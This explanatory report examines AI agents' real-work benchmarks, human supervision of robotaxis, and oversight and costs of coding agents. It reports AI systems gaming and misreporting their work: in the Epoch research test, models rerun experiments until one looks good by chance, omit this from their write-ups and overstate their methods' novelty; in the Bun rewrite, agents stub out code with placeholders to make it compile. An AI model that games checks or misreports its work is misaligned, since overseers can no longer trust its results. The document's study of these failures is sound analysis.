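In October 2026 Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, described an Epoch AI test of whether models could make a research discovery on their own. Epoch chose a recent method called SDPO, in which an AI model learns from its previous mistakes during training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, no internet access, and instructions to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The measure was:

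score = the model's improvement over the existing method ÷ SDPO's improvement

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35%. But its method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from repeating nearly identical runs until one looked good by chance. After correcting for both, Epoch put the score at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Neither model's write-up gave an honest account of its repeated runs. Fable 5's working notes described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both models also presented their methods as newer than they were, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

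These scores may make AI look worse at research than it is. Epoch compared the models with a human idea that had already succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try don't. The comparison also used only one method, which is a very small sample. However, two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the SDPO paper and still didn't match its results, so a lack of ideas wasn't the models' only problem. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, but it didn't mention where that part came from.

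Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar finding in July 2026 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Building and running an experiment is evidently much closer to being automated than deciding what would count as a convincing answer.

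### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

Tests of the same model can give very different results. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, ran GPT-5.2 as a customer support agent in a simulated online computer shop, which makes it possible to compare three tests of that model:

| Test | The model's task | What counts as success | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|---|
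| GDPval | One office task, with the files it needs | An expert ranks it level with or above a professional's work | 70.9% |
| Simulated shop | A support request, with access to the shop's records | An AI judge finds that it meets a checklist written by people | About 60% |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | Human evaluators think a client would accept it | 2.5% |

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer, so project length does not seem to explain the models' failures. For the same reason, it rejected time horizons as a way to summarise its results. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Many of the projects also require an agent to operate graphics, sound or video software and to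 deliver several files that fit together, while office documents require much less of this.

People who write tests also usually explain what they want, whereas customers and colleagues leave out whatever seems obvious. In the simulated shop, GPT-5 had to decide which support tickets belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. GPT-5 found the ticket but did not classify it as a return. Another customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name on her account should be Sarah Kim. GPT-5 treated this as a request to change the name, but she was only telling the shop how to find her.

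Weaker models failed at more basic things. Several searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the shop's records spelled it as one word, and told the customer that the shop didn't sell it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried a different search. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the best models of December 2025 could mostly use tools and make plans, and that their remaining failures usually came from missing what a request implied.

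Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which involves plenty of this unwritten context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular staff tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the available points in October 2026. In February, an Epoch researcher had tried to automate his own job and judged that AI failed every task. But the October score includes partial credit, so a report that meets 13 of 20 requirements earns 65% even though nobody could publish it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

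Automatic grading tends to raise scores too. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that people who maintain software projects rejected half of the AI code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a popular set of programming problems. The code worked, but it was poorly written or broke the project's conventions.

The Center for AI Safety found that using an AI model as the judge doesn't solve this. It built one that opened the files as a client would, and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

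| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress between human evaluations. It failed to judge absolute quality because checking a 3D project requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. Customers who hope to use a second AI to decide which results to trust would face the same problem.

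### Reading the scores as forecasts

The Remote Labor Index probably understates how useful agents are. It gives no credit for an incomplete project, even one that a freelancer could finish in an hour, and it includes much more design, video and 3D work than most office jobs do. Its latest results also predate Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6. The low success rate matters to a studio that sells finished animations but is of little use to an accounting firm.

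GDPval errs in the other direction, because somebody has already decided what needs doing, described it clearly and gathered the files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to rise as models become more useful, but argue that even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. The same applies to APEX-Agents, a test of tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting by the recruitment and data company Mercor. Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score, 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

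Time horizons also tend to overstate how well AI does ordinary work. On tasks that employees gave to AI, Naam put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas he extrapolated six to nine hours from test scores. Some of that difference may not reflect AI's ability, since employees sometimes ask for things that are vague or impossible. Time horizons may also be too low in one respect, because METR's setup may not get the best out of a model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* said before the November update that METR didn't test Claude Code or Codex, the products in which programmers use these models.

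New tests tend to begin with low scores because their designers look for tasks that current models fail. The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026, and the best model scores 12% on it (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). The test covers difficult fields such as chip design and materials science and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Its low scores are not evidence that AI has become less capable since GDPval, and they are of little use for predicting how AI will affect insurance clerks' jobs.

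Progress on a single test over time is more informative than the score on any of them, though the rate of progress varies with the type of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and says progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The freelance results suggest that AI is also improving quickly at other work, from a much lower starting point.

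None of these tests measures what an employer would gain. The freelance projects cost clients an average of $600 each. If Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of them, each attempt saves about $95 in freelancers' fees on average. A client who spent the full $150 on computing would lose money even if checking were free. If checking the work cost another $50, the agent would have to succeed on one project in three to break even. Halving the computing cost would lower that to about one in five. A client who could tell in advance which projects suited the agent would do much better, and for many firms learning to do this may be worth more than a slightly better model.

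## Human supervision of driverless cars

Companies have been setting public deadlines for AI to take over driving for longer than for almost any other job. Even without a driver, a car can still need a lot of human work. The operator of a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, pays people to guide the software in unclear situations and to retrieve the car when it gets stuck. The two best-known American operators, Tesla and Waymo, took opposite approaches. Tesla promised cars that could drive themselves almost anywhere, and repeatedly missed its deadlines. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service in one limited area after another.

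### Ten years of Tesla deadlines

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the first promise in the table to reporters, the second to investors, and the next two on earnings calls. He made the last one at Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, as reported in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Date | Promise | Deadline | What Tesla operated at the deadline |
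|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Driver assistance that needed constant attention; no such trip |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | No robotaxis; trial software that selected customers had to supervise |
| January 2025 | Paid driverless rides in Austin | June 2025 | A small paid service in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat |
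| July 2025 | Driverless rides for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Rides in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in the car |
| December 2026 | Driverless systems that work "everywhere on Earth" | End of 2027 | Still open; eight cities in Texas and Florida in December 2026 |

Most of the million robotaxis were supposed to be customers' own cars, which Tesla would convert with a software update, so Tesla missed the target because its software wasn't good enough, not because it lacked cars.

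Tesla launched its service by the June 2025 deadline, but the cars were still supervised. An employee in the passenger seat, called a safety monitor, watched the road and could stop the car. Because the monitor stayed in the car for the whole ride, the service used at least as many hours of labour per ride as an ordinary taxi. Tesla began carrying passengers without monitors in January 2026. In *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, Bonk (2026) reported in August that the Austin fleet appeared to have stopped using them.

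Tesla's driverless service had covered 10 million miles by December, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla reported no injuries between January 22 and October 18. This is progress after a decade of missed deadlines, though Waymo drove more than three times as far in California alone between July and September.

Musk's latest promise is the only one in the table with a probability, 99%. If it fails, its Brier score will be 0.98, almost the worst possible. But it isn't clear what would count as failure. *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (trend, 2026) reported that Musk would be "shocked" if the software didn't work everywhere in 2027, but that he said its availability would depend on regulators. Tesla could therefore claim to have kept the promise even in countries that don't allow the software. Nine European Union countries have approved Tesla's "Full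 Self-Driving" product, but it still requires a driver to supervise it.

### Waymo's slower route

Waymo has also missed dates. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience driverless cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. In 2018 Waymo announced that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for it in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day.

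*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars and was providing more than half a million paid rides a week. That is over 70,000 rides a day, or about 7% of the number Waymo had suggested in 2018. Still, Waymo was running a large taxi business without drivers, which no company did in 2020.

Reports differ on how many places Waymo serves, probably because some count neighbouring cities separately. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives the company's figure of 13 operating areas. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives 14 cities, and Stumpf counts 15.

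Most of the cars are in three of those areas, so a count of cities makes the service look more evenly spread than it is. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, relays Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Houston and Orlando have just over 50 each, and Denver has a few dozen.

Waymo's cars can't go everywhere even within these areas. The company had opened freeways to them in five of the areas, but stopped using freeways for more than two months until the end of July 2026. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped driving on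 freeways nationwide, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

### How a driverless car gets help

Remote assistance is advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle that is stuck or unsure. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, give a truck the kind of advice a dispatcher gives a human driver, for example about an unusual road closure. They can't steer, brake or accelerate the truck. Senator Edward Markey's office published this reply to his questions together with letters from six other companies.

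In Waymo's letter, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, describes how workers advise its cars. If a car reaches a partly blocked lane, for example, its software requests advice while continuing to control the car. Waymo's system sends the request to an available worker with the right training, who answers a question or suggests a path around the obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against what the car's sensors detect, then uses or rejects it. The worker then takes the next request, usually from a different car.

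An exchange between a car and a worker typically lasts only seconds, and the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. In one Waymo demonstration, a worker suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that route. Some requests have nothing to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean. Waymo's staff don't watch particular cars for trouble, so the software must detect when it needs help.

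Remote driving is a different job, because a person directly controls the vehicle's movement. Tesla says in its letter that it allows this as a last resort, to avoid waiting for someone to reach a stuck car. A worker may take over when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Musk told shareholders in December that staff now move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Waymo has a much more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Stumpf writes that Waymo needs remote staff to steer cars out of traffic jams, but Waymo denies in its letter that it has any remote drivers.

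The difference between driving a car remotely and advising it matters for safety as well as labour. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and staff in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds for staff in the Philippines. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Longer delays are acceptable when staff only give advice, because the car keeps avoiding collisions by itself while it waits.

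Tesla's letter also shows how loosely companies use the word "autonomous". It says the company's "fully autonomous" service in Austin began in June 2025, when every car still carried an employee to monitor it.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best staffing figures that any operator has published. In February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week the cars gave more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles. The time on duty for each ride is:

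70 people × 168 hours a week = 11,760 hours

11,760 hours × 60 ÷ 400,000 rides = about 1.8 minutes per ride

These figures show that Waymo's cars are not secretly under remote control, since seventy people can't drive thousands of cars. If the cars average 15 miles per hour, they spend about 267,000 hours a week on the road, almost 23 hours for every hour an assistant is on duty.

The 1.8 minutes includes time that assistants spend waiting for requests, so the average ride gets less help than that, and many rides probably get none. Waymo also employs more assistants than the 70 on duty at any one time. Covering 11,760 hours a week takes 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. That is about one employee for every ten cars, compared with one on duty for every 43.

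Remote assistants are also a small part of the workforce. McNamara's letter lists mechanics, electricians, security guards, staff who prepare the cars for passengers, and professional drivers who test the technology. Waymo must also pay engineers to improve the software and people to recover stranded cars. It hasn't published enough information to calculate the total labour.

Suppose a human taxi driver spends half an hour on each ride, including waiting and driving to the passenger. Replacing that driver with 1.8 minutes of remote assistance saves about 188,000 hours over 400,000 weekly rides, or the work of 4,700 full-time drivers. On this rough estimate, Waymo's service saves labour overall unless it needs at least 4,700 more support staff and engineers than an ordinary taxi fleet of the same size. The number of engineers it needs is largely fixed, so the labour saving per ride should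 increase as the fleet grows.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, needed much more help. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The two staffing figures are compatible because most operations workers weren't remote assistants. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

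Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, a website that promotes good news about technology. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. They have since relaxed the rule, which reflected their caution and their worry about taxi drivers' jobs, so it doesn't show how much help the cars needed.

### When many cars need help at once

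An average is a poor guide to how many staff a fleet needs in an emergency. On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California regulators that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area during the outage. At about 5 p.m., their requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and some cars waited at junctions for replies.

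Cars that get stuck for unrelated reasons rarely all need help at once, so a small team can serve thousands of them. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same time. If Waymo had as many assistants during the blackout as it did two months later, each would have had about 12 affected cars to help, even if staff had ignored every other city.

During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of its service the next day. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though not all of them were at dark traffic lights. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During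 Crises* (2025). Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said after the outage that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as without power, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut, but an unfamiliar emergency could cause another surge in requests.

### What seven companies told a senator

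In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how often remote staff intervened and how often their advice changed what a vehicle did. All seven declined to give figures, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. May Mobility and Waymo called the numbers confidential. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

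Waymo withheld its raw count of requests, arguing that it would mislead people because its software resolves most of them alone. It also withheld the share of requests that led to advice that changed the driving plan, which Markey had asked for and which would have met this reasonable objection. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at handling such obstacles, but without the total number of interactions it doesn't show that they need less help.

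Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California at 161,824 stops between July and September 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one for every 200 miles. The state's utilities commission defines a reportable stop as one of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. If the published count follows that definition, it leaves out the much more common requests that staff answer in seconds. Waymo's rate can't be compared directly with Cruise's figure of help every 2.5 to 5 miles, which probably included brief requests.

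The companies also assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. Waymo's letter said that its software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and that the company checks this in every release cycle. Zoox promised that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality. A finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, casts doubt on these assurances. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

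The safeguard works best when the software can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist, and less well when the car requests human help because the software can't identify what is in front of it. The software may then have no other information with which to catch a wrong answer.

Markey's office suggests that the assistant may not have held a US driving licence or may have seen outdated images, but it offers no evidence for either. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, though Waymo trains them in American road rules and gives the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. The companies haven't published how often assistants are wrong, and one error can't establish that rate.

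### What a ride costs

Waymo doesn't publish its cost per mile, and Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of other young businesses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Waymo makes a profit in an established city such as Phoenix. Ehsan says Alphabet pays for Waymo's expansion partly from its search and cloud businesses, and Stumpf reports that Waymo also arranged $5 billion in debt in 2026. Neither fact proves that the rides lose money, since a profitable company may also borrow to grow.

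A new car from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr costs Waymo an estimated $98,000 to $115,000 with its sensors, compared with about $200,000 for the older Jaguar (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In October each car gave about 125 rides a week. If a car lasts five years at that rate, its purchase price comes to about $6.15 per ride for a Jaguar and $3.30 for a Zeekr. At $30 an hour, remote assistance would cost about 88 cents per ride, and less if the Philippine staff earn much less than that. The price of the car probably affects Waymo's profits considerably more than the pay of its remote assistants does.

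Empty driving raises the cost of each ride. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles in California, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. At that share, the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover about 1.9 miles of driving. Human taxi drivers also travel empty, but they don't need a remote assistant. Hubbard found that stops needing remote help rise with miles driven, whether or not the car has a passenger.

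### From some cities to everywhere

Waymo has largely fulfilled the promise of driverless cars, but years late and only within a limited area. Brin promised them within five years. They took eight, and were then available only in part of Phoenix. People in San Francisco can now routinely order a car with no driver to get across town, even if it has to avoid the freeway.

Tesla is still far from keeping the larger promise of a car that people could own and send anywhere. Its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, runs only within set areas and has no steering wheel or pedals, so an owner can't take over and drive it further. Tesla hasn't finished the software that would let owners move a stuck Cybercab remotely, and Musk has said it is dangerous to "give everyone on the internet" that ability. He expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of the fleet. The need to rescue stuck cars is one reason robotaxis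 suit companies with staff on call better than private owners.

Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, the same number it announced with Jaguar in 2018. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty at all times. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars have been sending fewer requests per mile. But in California, stops with remote help stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The cars were returning to freeways during that time, which may have hidden an improvement elsewhere.

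## Human supervision and cost of AI agents in offices and software

Robotaxi companies employ staff to help cars that get stuck. Companies that use AI agents for office work or software seldom have a separate team to help the agents. Usually the employee who asked for the work also checks it, and hardly anyone records how long that takes. The most detailed evidence comes from the people who build the agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*, a paper presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They kept the 86 of 306 survey responses that described an agent already in use or in a pilot.

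Most of these agents had little freedom. Of 60 agents whose developers reported step counts, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Short runs limit how far small errors can add up. One agent, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and lists the risks, in that order. Another investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the live system.

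According to the paper's summary, 74% of the agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 developers answered that question, and they could name several methods. People therefore check the output of about 23 of the 31 agents, but may not do most of the checking. Because the sample is so small, the true share of agents that people check could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. About half of the 31 also use an AI model as a judge. In the interviews, every team with an AI judge also had human reviewers, who typically saw the answers the judge scored with low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

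Pan and colleagues also report that 93% of the agents serve people rather than other software. A person therefore sees the results but may not examine them carefully.

The sample isn't typical of companies. The researchers found respondents through events and an online course at the University of California, Berkeley, and through their professional networks. They interviewed only teams whose employers let them talk, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is good evidence of how developers got agents to work in 2025, but it can't show how often they succeeded, because failed projects are largely missing. It also doesn't measure hours of supervision. Although 80% of developers wanted to raise productivity, only 39% had compared their agent with people or ordinary software doing the same job.

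The figures are also old for this field. The teams named models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which could handle only much shorter tasks than models from late 2026 can. Developers may have loosened the limits since then.

### How long agents run before someone steps in

AI companies can record how customers use their agents, and these records are more reliable than developers' own accounts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured how long Claude Code worked each time before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

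Half of these runs lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. These longest runs then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a better model may finish the same job sooner and a failing one may run for an hour and achieve nothing. What users do during the run is more informative. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users.

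Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a selection effect may account for part of the difference. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who got poor results from the agent would probably have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

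Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction. The agent also stopped by itself, usually to offer a choice between approaches, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, and the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

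Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of these agents' actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving every action is less practical. An AI model classified the actions without information about later checks in customers' own systems, so the true share may be higher. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are a weak guide to other office work.

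Anthropic concludes from this that models could work more independently than people let them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make similar arguments. All three companies sell AI and benefit if customers use more of it. The best evidence for the overhang is that the longest runs grew longer steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were learning to trust models they already had.

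Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Given that success rate, and because failure has no consequences in the tests, people doing real work have good reason to step in much earlier.

In later data from Anthropic, Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, about half of a normal working week. They probably spent some of that time waiting, but the total is hard to reconcile with the idea that people hand over a job and leave.

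### Approving without reading

A count of approvals can greatly overstate how much supervision an agent gets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of its plans for a whole job. The high approval rate is partly reasonable because most single actions are harmless, but people also seem to stop reading the requests after the first few dozen.

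A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI system that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

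The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask can do more work. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that more careful testers would probably only have narrowed it.

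In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscriptions, and in late October it announced the same for most of its other apps. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Anthropic says that among business customers, people who use the checker submit about 25% more code changes. Those who chose it may have been more productive anyway, so the checker may account for only part of the difference.

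This change means far fewer human approvals, but it probably removes little real supervision. The remaining human work is to judge the plan beforehand and the result afterwards. At the driverless vehicle company Nuro, for example, research agents work through the night and engineers review their output in the morning. A checker that misses 11% of dangerous commands is still a serious risk where one mistake could destroy a company's data, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

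### Two large rewrites

The most impressive cases of agents working with little human help are rewrites of existing programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents moved Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised the agents, which finished the job in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

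Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code into the new language. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents ran at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changes, so the first agent's reasoning couldn't affect their reviews.

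Little of this worked on the first attempt. Within two minutes of starting the full run, agents were overwriting each other's work. Later, when Sumner told them to make the code compile (pass the language's checks and become a working program), some replaced the faulty parts with empty placeholders. Each time, he corrected the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents, which was a lot of supervision in total but very little per line of code.

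GitHub's project was larger and slower. The company rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, describes it as unaffordable before agents existed (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Toub replaced one component at a time while his colleagues kept adding features. He estimated that the project took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

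GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because the engineer, Toub, had teammates who built the parts that connect the software to other programs and reviewed the work. No person read all of the new code. The sets of changes averaged over 6,000 lines, far more than a reviewer can examine closely.

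Both companies could accept code that nobody had fully read because they had other ways to check it. The agents could follow the old program, so they rarely had to guess what the new one should do. Bun also had more than 60,000 automated tests, which worked equally well on both versions because they were written in TypeScript. The Rust compiler also produced a list of about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through.

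An even cheaper rewrite relied on similar conditions. In about a week, one engineer at the internet company Cloudflare spent about $1,100 on AI to reproduce 94% of the functions of Next.js, a popular system for building websites. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* lists a well-specified target among the conditions Cloudflare considered essential.

During a rewrite, engineers normally keep adding features to the old program while others copy it, so the copy stays incomplete. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how this can stretch a nine-month estimate to more than two years. A rewrite that takes 11 days avoids this problem because the old program barely has time to change.

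Even so, the tests missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the feature worked for developers but failed for users. But the new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one, and Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June without apparent trouble.

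Both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Microsoft owns GitHub. The engineers themselves estimated how long people would have needed, and nobody can check those estimates, but many people use the finished programs. The companies very probably could not have produced them so quickly without AI.

According to Engineer's Codex, new programs are harder for agents than rewrites because there is no old version to show how a screen should feel or whether a feature should exist, and people often work this out by trying things. Much office work is more like writing a new program than rewriting an old one, since a marketing plan, for example, has no set of 60,000 tests to check it against.

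### Paying for an agent

The AI bill for a project depends mostly on how much text the agents read. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Sumner's agents read 5.9 billion tokens of new text, reread 72 billion tokens stored from earlier requests, and wrote 690 million. He estimates the total cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

He doesn't give the price of each kind of token, but a rough calculation is possible. Anthropic has usually charged five times as much for writing as for reading new text, and a tenth as much for rereading stored text. With those ratios, the total implies these prices:

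| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text read | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 |
| Stored text reread | 72 billion | $1 | $72,000 |
| Text written | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 |
| Total | | | $165,500 |

Reading therefore accounted for about four fifths of the bill. An agent has to reread its instructions, the code and its earlier actions each time it acts, which makes long tasks expensive even if the result is short. Having two agents review each piece of work also adds a lot of reading.

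Human review can easily cost more than the AI. Suppose GitHub had paid engineers $150 an hour to read all 800,000 lines of the new code at 500 lines an hour. That would have taken 1,600 hours and cost $240,000, twice as much as the AI. The project was cheap largely because automatic tests replaced most of this reading.

An agent that does office work every day has further costs. A firm must connect it to its own systems, have people review the results, redo the failures, and keep the agent working as models change:

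cost per request = AI use + review + failures + (monthly cost of integration and maintenance ÷ requests per month)

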